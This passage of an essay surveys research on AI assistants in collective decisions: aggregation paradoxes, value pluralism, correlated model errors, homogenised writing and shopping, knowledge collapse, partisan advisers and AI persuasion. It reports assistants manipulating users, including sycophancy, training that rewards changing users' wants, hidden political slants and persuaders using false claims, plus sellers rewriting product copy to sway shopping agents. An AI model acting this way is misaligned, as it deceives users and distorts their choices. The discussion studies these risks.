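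The neighbours could vote on the two reasons and accept whatever follows. The street would then close, although two of the three think it should stay open. Or they could vote only on the closure and leave the street open, but then they could not give a justification that most of them believe. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, whether majority voting or another, can guarantee consistent group judgements if it treats all people alike and all the linked questions alike.

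A ballot on the closure alone hides the contradiction. Assistants that report their users' views on every underlying question would reveal it, and covering more questions would make conflicts among the answers more likely. An AI system asked to write a joint statement could hide the contradiction again with wording as vague as that of Habermolt's winning statements.

The better remedy is for Ben or Carol to reconsider. Traffic counts on the next street might persuade Ben that the danger would not move there. His assistant could find those counts, but if it only reports his present opinion, the group will stay inconsistent.

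### Values without a common scale

No amount of evidence would settle some disagreements. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected the ancient belief that all good things are ultimately compatible. He held that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, and that more of one can mean less of another. This view, called value pluralism, differs from the claim that values are merely matters of taste. Closing a street to traffic, for example, gives children freedom to play but makes it harder for a disabled neighbour to reach her door. Both matter, so the residents give up something worth having whichever they choose.

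Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gave a test for whether options are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Suppose a woman is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and thinks neither is better. The law firm then offers her another £1,000 a year. If the careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra money would make law the better choice. If she still doesn't think law is better, the careers were not equal, so they are incommensurable.

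The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes options that lack a common unit of measurement from options that can't be compared, though this term can refer to both. Someone can judge that a close friendship matters more than a slightly better car without measuring them in the same unit. Chang also argues that "better", "worse" and "equal" are not the only possible verdicts. The two careers may be "on a par", so the woman can compare them and still find that neither is better.

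A delegate that has to give a definite answer would misrepresent someone who finds the options on a par, however well it knew her. Suppose 40 residents want to close a street, 30 want it open, and 30 find the options on a par. If the undecided residents abstain, the street closes. If their delegates decide by how often each of them drives, and all vote to keep it open, the street stays open by 60 votes to 40. The outcome would then depend on how the software chooses for undecided residents.

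Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant in such a case would stay neutral about the result and help the user make an informed choice, without pretending to know which option is better. This is good guidance for an assistant that advises the user, but a delegate acting alone could follow it only by abstaining.

Adding more voters does not solve this problem either. The jury theorem says that large groups of independent and fairly reliable voters tend to be right, but it applies only when there is a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that people who appeal to the theorem on questions of value must assume such an answer exists, though they are often unsure that it does.

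### Should everything have a price?

People trade some values against each other every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the examples of weighing quality against cost when buying groceries, and time against comfort when planning a trip. Krier's proposal to let agents price externalities would extend such trade-offs to clean air and the look of a street.

Elizabeth Anderson objects to such extensions in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use a tool, respect a colleague and love a child, and each attitude calls for different treatment. Markets suit goods that people properly value for use. A seller needs to know what a buyer will pay but not why, and a dissatisfied customer can leave without arguing. A group that handles every good this way treats them all as things to use. On this view, a resident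 may reasonably refuse to name a price for an old market square because she thinks money is the wrong way to value it.

Anderson's objection has force in disputes over neighbourhood character, because what the group should do depends on reasons that the price leaves out. Suppose one homeowner wants £40,000 to accept a block of flats because it would hide a view he loves, and another wants the same amount because he dislikes the sort of people who would live there. A price mechanism gives the two demands equal weight. In a public debate, the second man would have to give his reason or invent a better one, and his neighbours could reject it.

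But the trade-off remains even when people refuse to set a price. If residents block 50 flats to protect their street's character, 50 households will have to live somewhere else. Krier's plan to make the residents compensate the people who lose out would at least force them to weigh that loss. Anderson's objection supports arguing about the reasons before anyone makes an offer, but it does not show that the residents should win.

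Anderson's case is stronger for the child with asthma, whose family's agent would charge trucks for bringing fumes into the street. The parents would be selling exposure that harms their child, who is too young to consent. The price they ask would also depend on how much they need the money. Suppose a truck driver would save £8 by taking either of two residential streets. A poor family on one street asks for £5, and a rich family on the other asks for £50. The driver will take the poor family's street, even if the two children are equally ill.

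Krier could reply that trucks now pass both houses for free, so any fee would leave the children better off. He could add that regulation also puts an implicit price on health, since a legal limit on fumes still permits some harm. Both points are correct, but a legal limit protects each child equally, whatever their parents earn. A city could combine the approaches by capping air pollution at a level nobody can pay to exceed and letting agents bargain over traffic within that limit.

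### The market and the forum

The political theorist Jon Elster argued in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) that politics should do more than count people's existing preferences. It should also be a forum in which people change their preferences by giving each other reasons in public. Elster gave two reasons. First, a shop has no need to question a choice that mostly affects the shopper, but a citizen's vote affects everyone. Second, people may have adapted their wishes to what they think they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

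The forum works partly because selfish arguments fail there. Ben cannot persuade his neighbours to keep the street open by saying that closing it would cost him money. He has to argue that deliveries matter to the whole area, and others can then ask whether a loading bay round the corner would do. Elster expected people who have to argue in terms of the common good to come to care about it over time.

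He did not think discussion could replace voting. People run out of time before they agree, and some agree only to conform. But discussion can make voting work better. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) compared people's rankings before and after organised deliberation and found that the rankings came closer to fitting the single scale that prevents cycles. Participants came closer to agreeing on what they disagreed about, though they generally did not come to agree on what to do.

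More accurate AI delegates would not solve this problem, because even a delegate that perfectly represents what its user wants this morning treats that preference as final. Lazar and Manuali note that developers could partly fix this by asking users again, but that would not restore the deliberation that voting by proxy removes. They think seeing a question from an opponent's side, and changing one's mind as a result, is valuable in itself as well as for the decisions it produces. They add that open political conflict brings out facts that would otherwise stay hidden, and that new ideas come from people who take part in public life.

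In the Google DeepMind budget experiment, people who followed their agent's discussion revised their own budgets almost as much as those who spoke for themselves. But the other speakers were also AI agents, so no participant had to face another person. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people compromise more readily when they meet in person.

The same comparison should apply to the forum. Lazar and Manuali criticise AI experiments for placing participants in calm, jury-like conditions where any method would look good. Elster's forum is also an ideal, and a real public meeting may attract only a dozen people who have strong opinions and a free evening. An assistant could improve that meeting by submitting the views of a nurse who works nights and cannot attend. The deliberative objection is strongest against delegates that replace the meeting, and it gives little reason to reject assistants that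 prepare people for it.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) offer a way to use AI in the forum without letting it decide. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure people use to find it. The three neighbours, for example, have no preferred option as a group until they choose how to vote. Any summary of public opinion is therefore one reasonable picture among several. They compare it to a compass that helps people find their way, rather than a fixed point that prescribes the route.

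Revel and Pénigaud judge descriptions of a group's views by two standards. People should recognise themselves in the result, and they should have reflected on their own position in light of other people's values. An ordinary poll can meet the first standard, but it collects instant reactions. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers questions, studies and debates the subject in small groups, and then answers again. This comes closer to meeting both standards, but the organisers still choose the options in advance. Revel and Pénigaud suggest that language models could draw out people's reasons in conversation and then summarise where the group agrees, where it cannot agree, and why.

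They oppose using these summaries to make binding decisions. Their proposal also assumes, as they acknowledge, that models can summarise reflective opinions faithfully. The mistakes models have made with public comments are a reason for caution. But when a summary is only advice, the people it describes can correct it before anyone acts on it.

### Norms agreed by the people affected

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than try to combine everyone's preferences. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road without first working out every other driver's preferences. A personal assistant would serve its user within limits. It might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and it would refuse if asked to help. A norm against hoarding public bookings would stop the assistant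 in the earlier example from reserving every free evening at the tennis courts.

The approach avoids some of the problems above because people can agree on a rule without agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Asha might support a limit on tennis bookings because she thinks it is fair, and Ben because he wants to play on Thursdays. The approach also requires less of AI companies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that no developer has an incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, but that self-interested companies and users may accept rules that benefit everyone.

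The norms need not reflect a simple majority either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto over systems that copy their work. When people judge how harmful something is, the judgments of those most affected could count for more, and in cases of serious disagreement the person who objects most strongly might even decide. In the case of the diesel fumes, this would favour the child with asthma over drivers who want to save a few minutes.

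If the parties cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow the norms people would have agreed to had they negotiated. Where an AI system hardly affects anyone else, they see no great loss if each user goes their own way. They acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when the systems seriously harm others, and that it could lead to exploitation or mutually destructive conflict. They argue that people can still negotiate at least minimum safety standards, but this is more a hope than a way of reaching agreement in the cases where a group most needs a decision.

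Choosing the norms is also a collective choice. Residents' votes on three possible rules for assistants can cycle, just as votes about the street can. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify points in an AI system's development where public preferences matter, from whether to build it to what data and goals to use. They propose judging methods for these choices by formal conditions, as Arrow did for voting rules. At each point someone must also decide how much weight different groups should have. The researchers want the public to settle that too, but the public would need a rule for that decision as well.

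Steingrüber and Baum question whether public participation can justify an AI system's rules, as its supporters hope. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, so nobody can justify the rules simply by proving them correct. Letting the people affected decide is supposed to supply a political justification instead. But if 60 residents impose a rule on the assistants of the other 40, supporters still have to explain why the vote makes that coercion legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor democratic procedures may be enough alone, and suggest combining the two, with safeguards against any one group monopolising AI.

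Even so, people can agree more easily on a few broad norms than on a ranking of every outcome, and those norms would prevent some of the harm that unlimited loyalty allows. They would not settle what Asha, Ben and Carol should do about their street, because none of their three options breaks a rule they all accept.

### "Thick" models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the argument beyond individual assistants. (Zhi-Xuan is a core contributor to both papers, so they are not independent replies.) They attribute the gap between direct and social alignment partly to institutions that reward the wrong things. For example, a user may want meaningful connection with friends, but a social media company measures this as daily active users, and investors see only quarterly revenue. Each measure leaves out more of what the user cared about.

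Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how computers represent values. A list of preferences can record that someone chose work over family, but not whether she did so from ambition or under pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" carry more meaning, but they do not determine whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would record what a value is for, how it relates to other values and what social practices give it meaning. An assistant could then tell lasting commitments from passing impulses, and agents could negotiate over reasons as well as outcomes.

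Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. In one case, participants considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in that conversation. Someone who began by citing the Bible might end up stressing the chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. An algorithm combined these judgements into a network to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not selected.

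This is encouraging evidence that people can accept a collective result on a divisive subject, but participants were asked how a chatbot should talk to one girl. People who agree that she should consult a mentor may still disagree completely about what the law should allow. The method also filters out slogans and ideology, so somebody has to decide what counts as ideology. A participant who believes that scripture settles the matter could reasonably feel that the interview had changed the subject. Lazar and Manuali note that an earlier version of the method loses a great deal by reducing whole conversations to a few values. When people disagree about which value is wiser, their combined judgements can form a cycle, which the algorithm must break by some rule.

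Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. For now, the useful part of the idea is that an assistant should pass on its user's reasons along with their preferences. Carol's objection to the fee led to a compromise only because somebody knew why she disliked it.

### One model for everyone

Advocates of personal assistants can also argue that if everyone uses one model with the same defaults, its developer has already settled many disagreements without a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that when most raters fail to notice a kind of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgements will almost certainly cause harm. Separate assistants would at least preserve the minority's view until the group decides.

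Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, give a sense of how much disagreement a single model has to override. They analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other single value.

These percentages exaggerate the disagreement because the answers averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it. Direct conflicts between answers are better evidence of disagreement. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 objected and 22 had mixed views. Of the 162 who mentioned limits on what AI will say or do, 106 wanted them, 38 opposed them and 18 had mixed views. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers, and two researchers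 who classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

Personal assistants can easily resolve the disagreement about seeming human. A single warm model would disappoint the 76 and a single impersonal one the 131, but separate assistants can give each person what they asked for. No collective choice is necessary, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. Limits on content are harder to personalise, because an assistant that will write anything for its user can harm other people. The decision about the street is harder still, because the street can't be closed for Asha and open for Ben.

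People also disagree about what truthfulness requires. Some respondents wanted claims backed by expert consensus, others wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were censoring. An assistant could faithfully follow any of these instructions. But if Asha's assistant relies on the council's traffic engineers and Ben's prefers their critics, the two may arrive at the meeting with different figures for how many cars use the street. They would have to settle the figures before they could usefully argue about whether to close it.

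## Would people who rely on similar assistants come to think and choose alike?

Asha's and Ben's assistants might disagree about the traffic because they rely on different sources. They might also agree too readily, because although each is tailored to its own user, both may run on the same underlying model. Only a few companies build the most capable models. If the shared model has learned an exaggerated figure for how many accidents a street closure prevents, both neighbours can receive that figure, Asha in friendly prose and Ben in a terse list.

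People who use the same model could come to write alike, believe alike or choose alike, and any of these can happen without the others. A council loses little if every letter it receives opens in the same polished way, but it may make a serious mistake if they all rely on the same wrong figure.

### Why independent mistakes matter

The jury theorem, another of Condorcet's results, assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that their mistakes are independent, so that one voter's mistake is no clue to whether the next voter is mistaken too. The majority then becomes more and more reliable as the group grows. For an odd number *n* of voters who are each right with probability *p*,

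P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* above *n*/2

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

Suppose 1,001 voters must judge whether closing a street would reduce accidents, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. On average, about 551 are right. That number typically varies by chance by about 16 either way, so it very rarely falls below the 501 needed for a majority. The majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

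If all the voters follow an assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time, each of them does better than before, but the majority does much worse, because the vote now counts one opinion 1,001 times. If only some voters follow the assistant, then whenever it is wrong, the 501 correct votes needed for a majority must all come from the independent voters. At 55 per cent accuracy, that takes about 910 of them. So once more than about 9 per cent of voters follow the assistant, the majority is usually wrong whenever the assistant is.

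| How the 1,001 voters decide | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All judge independently | 55% | 99.9% |
| 50 follow the assistant | 55.7% | 98% |
| 100 follow the assistant | 56.5% | 81% |
| 200 follow the assistant | 58% | 70% |
| All follow the assistant | 70% | 70% |

The top row overstates how independent voters were before AI. Voters read the same newspapers and repeat what their neighbours say, so a town that swaps one popular newspaper for one popular assistant may lose no independence. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority vote among independent voters is almost always wrong, and the town would do far better to follow the assistant.

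People can also consult an assistant without always following its advice. Suppose all 1,001 voters ask it, but each has an independent 55 per cent chance of noticing when it is wrong, and they rarely reject good advice. The majority would then be right about 99.9 per cent of the time on the questions the assistant gets wrong. This only works if the voters check in different ways. If they all check by asking a second assistant, the result depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

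### Whether different models make different mistakes

If five assistants are each right 70 per cent of the time, err independently and are followed by equal numbers of people, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With eleven such assistants, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. More competition among providers would therefore help if their models err independently.

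Different language models often make the same mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guesses among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

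When models make the same mistake, a wrong answer can win a vote that the correct answer would otherwise have won. Suppose 40 of 100 models answer a question correctly. If the other 60 divide evenly among three wrong answers, each gets 20 votes and the correct answer wins. If three-quarters of the 60 choose the same wrong answer, it gets 45 votes and wins. Two mistaken models would then agree roughly 60 per cent of the time.

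Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The outcome of a yes-or-no ballot depends more on how often models are wrong on the same questions. Suppose five assistants are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, and half of those mistakes come from a blind spot that all five share. The majority is then right about 81 per cent of the time, and adding hundreds of assistants with the same blind spot could not raise this above 85 per cent.

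Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys. Large question sets usually contain a few wrong official answers, and two good models that answer those questions correctly will both be marked wrong. The models are also old by now, and if the pattern has held, newer ones make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models' ratings of real CVs. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if every firm had ranked people at random. Firms filling the same job should partly agree about who is qualified, so not all of these rejections are mistakes. But a qualified applicant whom the models all underrate can be rejected by every firm.

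Personalisation does little to correct a factual mistake that assistants share, and it can make the mistake harder to spot. If Asha and Ben get the same wrong figure from their assistants in different words, with reasons suited to each of them, they may take their agreement as confirmation, though identical answers would have made them suspicious.

### Style

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests were ones people had made to a chatbot. Software scored how similar the answers were, up to a maximum of 1. Answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. For pairs of different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared it to a river.

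These scores look dramatic partly because Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two answers to the same question will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared them with pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

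Neither study measured how varied people's own answers would be. People, too, have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of human answers but didn't use it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared people's and models' answers on creative tasks and found the models' answers much more alike.

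A user might ask for something less ordinary. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with 15 models and 12 topics, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Measures of variety in the text rose sharply. Among answers that a labelling model could sort by their main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 34 per cent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), also questions whether prompting produces more than superficial variety. In Habermolt's records, longer notes about a user did not make that user's opinions more distinctive, which is another reason for doubt.

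The evidence so far concerns what models write, but Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied how models affect the people who use them, in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food essay and Christmas for the festival essay.

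The suggestions helped both groups finish about a third faster. AI-suggested text made up 53 per cent of the Indians' essays and 42 per cent of the Americans', though the Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. With suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. The study was small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided, and its sessions were brief.

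Agarwal and colleagues noticed in preliminary tests that the model switched to Indian suggestions once the user's text provided Indian context. This is good evidence that personalisation can reduce sameness of style. An assistant that had already been told its user was from Chennai would be less likely to suggest pizza first, but it might suggest the same famous dish to everyone from Chennai.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model how far personalisation could go. Let λ be the weight a writer gives to the assistant's style instead of their own preferred style. If everyone uses one shared model, the long-run difference between two people's styles shrinks to

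1 − λ

times the difference between the styles they prefer. If each has a model that learns from its user, the factor is

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

where ρ is the share of the model's new training that comes from its own user rather than from everyone. With λ at one half, a shared model halves the difference. A personalised one with ρ at two-thirds preserves three-quarters of it, and one that learns only from its user preserves all of it.

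That last result holds because each model in the theory gradually loses its initial style. A commercial assistant that keeps notes about its user but runs on a shared model never loses that model's style, so the formula probably overstates the effect of such notes.

Thejaswi and colleagues also find that writers conform more than is good for the group. A writer who adopts the common style gains clarity but makes it harder for others to stand out, and has no reason to take that effect into account. Loyal assistants would not remove this externality, since each would be right to tell its user to sound like everyone else. If nobody values distinctive writing, though, nothing is lost, and a common style makes letters easier to read.

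### Choice

An assistant that shops for its user can make people's purchases more alike without changing their tastes. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and had three models choose from eight products in each of several categories. They told the models to choose something good for "a typical person" who had given no particular requirements. In some categories, purchases were concentrated on a few products, and the models never bought some brands of stapler.

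The models differed in which products they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25 per cent of the time. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash substantially changed which products it chose, though the shop's stock was the same. If millions of people used that assistant, an update could cause a maker of office lamps to lose much of its trade overnight, even if neither its lamps nor its customers had changed.

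Sellers can also take advantage of these shared habits. A badge reading "Overall Pick" raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. When another AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, a quarter of the attempts produced a significant gain, one of them 23.6 percentage points. Human shoppers respond to badges and good copy too, but a seller has to persuade them separately, whereas a description that works on one model works for every customer who uses it.

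The experiment gave the agents no information about their users, so it shows what happens when an assistant fills gaps with its own defaults. Stated preferences reduce the sameness. The newest models almost always followed instructions about budget, colour or brand, and telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. They still favoured products near the top of the page, even when told to ignore position. An assistant may therefore buy Asha a cheap lamp and Ben a brass one, as they asked, but make the same choices for both on everything they didn't mention.

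Allouah and colleagues had no human shoppers for comparison, but *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared people with AI agents playing customers. The agents chose different products from people and gave more uniformly favourable accounts of the experience. They also put something in the basket in 76 of 80 sessions in which they were free to buy nothing. Playing a customer is different from serving one, but if the assistants used by a million households were this eager to complete purchases, it would cost those households a lot of money.

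### Good advice and the loss of shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that personal advice from assistants could do harm even when it is accurate. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone in a community can share, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A person's effort to learn produces both at once. A resident who wants to know how a closure would affect her own commute might look up the traffic counts, learn something about traffic in general and mention it to her neighbours.

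If an assistant tells her that her commute would take two minutes longer, she makes a better decision with less work. But she no longer adds anything to what her neighbours know. As others do the same, the general knowledge that people and assistants both draw on goes out of date. That makes effort less rewarding, so people put in even less. In the model, if people reduce their effort steeply enough when advice is good, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, although everyone still receives excellent advice about their own circumstances.

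An assistant of intermediate accuracy therefore produces the greatest welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest deliberately making personal recommendations less precise so that people still have reason to learn. They also find that better pooling of what people discover always helps. As signs that the process has begun, they cite research showing less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT can replace. These declines fit the theory, but they don't establish that people know less.

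*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) fairly objects that collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to good advice, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. It also considers deliberately imprecise AI mostly infeasible, since users could switch to a more precise competitor, and doubts that AI will remain unable to create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates its own knowledge. In that case, some general knowledge survives, but the same forces still reduce it unless AI can fully replace human discovery.

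People might also notice when knowledge is out of date. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in the 1980s that easy copying may leave a population no better off in the long run, because copiers gather no new information when conditions change. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which this paradox persists when people can copy from an AI system that tracks the population's average belief, but disappears if people learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. It is reasonable to hope that people will do this with restaurant tips, because they find out the same evening if a tip was bad. But a forecast about a street closure may take years to prove wrong, and by then nobody may connect the result with the advice.

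A related model supports keeping several sources of advice. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) assumes that people form beliefs by averaging those of others, and that an AI system learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Local systems, which learn from nearby people or from a single topic, reliably improve what people learn. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one question. A specialist AI for each town or subject would count as local in this sense, but many copies of one AI that differ only in their notes about users might not.

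### The opposite worry

Tailoring could also leave people with too little in common. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mention fewer useful options once they have a user's profile or have retrieved information about the user. The omissions differ between groups of users, and some follow social stereotypes. Before a meeting about changes to a street, a cyclist's assistant might mention a cycle lane and speed bumps, while a driver's mentions residents' parking and a one-way system. The two could arrive having considered none of the same options. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, would increase these differences.

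This kind of fragmentation divides the town without restoring the independence that the jury theorem needs. If an assistant tailors its answers to whether someone cycles, all the cyclists get similar answers and make similar mistakes. If 600 of the 1,001 voters are cyclists, they decide the vote, and the majority is right only as often as their assistants are.

The common sources needed for common facts can still be open to correction, so solving one problem need not aggravate the other. If every assistant cites the council's published traffic count, a resident who finds a mistake in it can correct it for everybody. When the same mistake is hidden in a model, each user sees only their own answer, and a correction in one conversation doesn't reach the others. Assistants could reasonably give everyone the same figures and list of options, note where experts disagree, and tailor the explanation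 of what each option would mean for the user.

### Assistants with a declared slant

Developers usually try to make assistants politically neutral. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. Those with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations than those with a neutral one. The benefit was larger when the assistant's views opposed the participant's own.

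The proposed explanation is that people think harder when an assistant seems partisan than when it seems neutral. Participants nevertheless underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. This gap between perceived and actual performance closed when participants saw two assistants with leanings on either side of their own.

Two opposed assistants have a further advantage for a group, because their mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 400 of the 1,001 voters follow a left-leaning assistant, 400 follow a right-leaning one, and 201 judge for themselves with 55 per cent accuracy. Each assistant is right 70 per cent of the time. If the assistants' mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 88 per cent of the time, since the independent voters usually tip the vote the right way when the assistants disagree. If their opposite slants mean they are never wrong on the same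 question, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. But if 600 voters follow the same assistant, it decides every vote, and the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

An assistant with a hidden slant would make its followers' mistakes more alike and give them no cue to start checking its advice. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats discussed political topics and divided a budget with the help of a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without learning which they had. The slanted models could sway their decisions.

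Declaring an assistant's slant makes it less influential, but also less popular. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers led some people to see a chatbot as biased. Those people found it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive, were somewhat less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted chatbots in general slightly less.

Few people are therefore likely to choose an adviser that disagrees with them, though the 2,500-person trials suggest that this kind would improve their judgement most. They may prefer one that seems neutral or shares their views. To get that benefit, a council could offer residents two openly opposed advisers before a vote, much as a court hears a lawyer for each side. That would suit a question such as whether the detour is dangerous. The trials tested how well individuals evaluate information, so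 the council would still have to find out whether a whole town votes better after hearing from both.

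## Could an assistant change what its user wants?

A council that gives residents two opposed advisers invites both to change people's minds. Such persuasion is normal in public debate, but it is a problem for the case for personal assistants, which depends on judging outcomes by how well they satisfy what people want. If an assistant helped shape those wants, satisfying them is weaker evidence that anyone is better off.

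Economists often treat satisfied preferences as a stand-in for welfare. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes two common objections: people may want something because they are misinformed, or because they have adapted to constrained circumstances. Assistants could make both problems worse. In the earlier example, a firm gains $900 from a noisy machine that does 100 residents $12 of harm each. Suppose the residents' assistants persuade them over a year to see noise as part of city life, so that each now puts the harm at $8. The total falls from $1,200 to $800, which is less than the firm's gain, so an efficient bargain leaves the machine running. Every assistant has reported its user's wishes accurately. If the residents really mind the noise less, they may be better off, but if they still sleep badly and have only stopped objecting, the outcome is bad for them.

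The same problem affects votes. If the assistants helped to form residents' opinions, a council that counts those opinions is partly counting what the assistants encouraged residents to think.

This influence can arise in three ways. Someone may deliberately use an assistant to persuade its user. Training may unintentionally teach the assistant that it can win users' approval by changing what they want. Or users may rely on the assistant so heavily that its suggestions gradually replace their own judgement.

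### Deliberate persuasion

AI systems are now very good at changing people's minds on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI.

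The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI, it still beat them by about 4 points.

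The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

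Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

However, a campaign only needs people to stay persuaded until they vote. Among participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders. Suppose 60 of 100 households oppose closing their street. If 48 per cent of them switched and no supporters did, the closure would win 69 to 31 instead of losing 40 to 60. Many of those who switched might return to opposing it within a year, but the street would already be closed.

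The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Neither had a detectable effect when the researchers offered participants a new £1 some months later.

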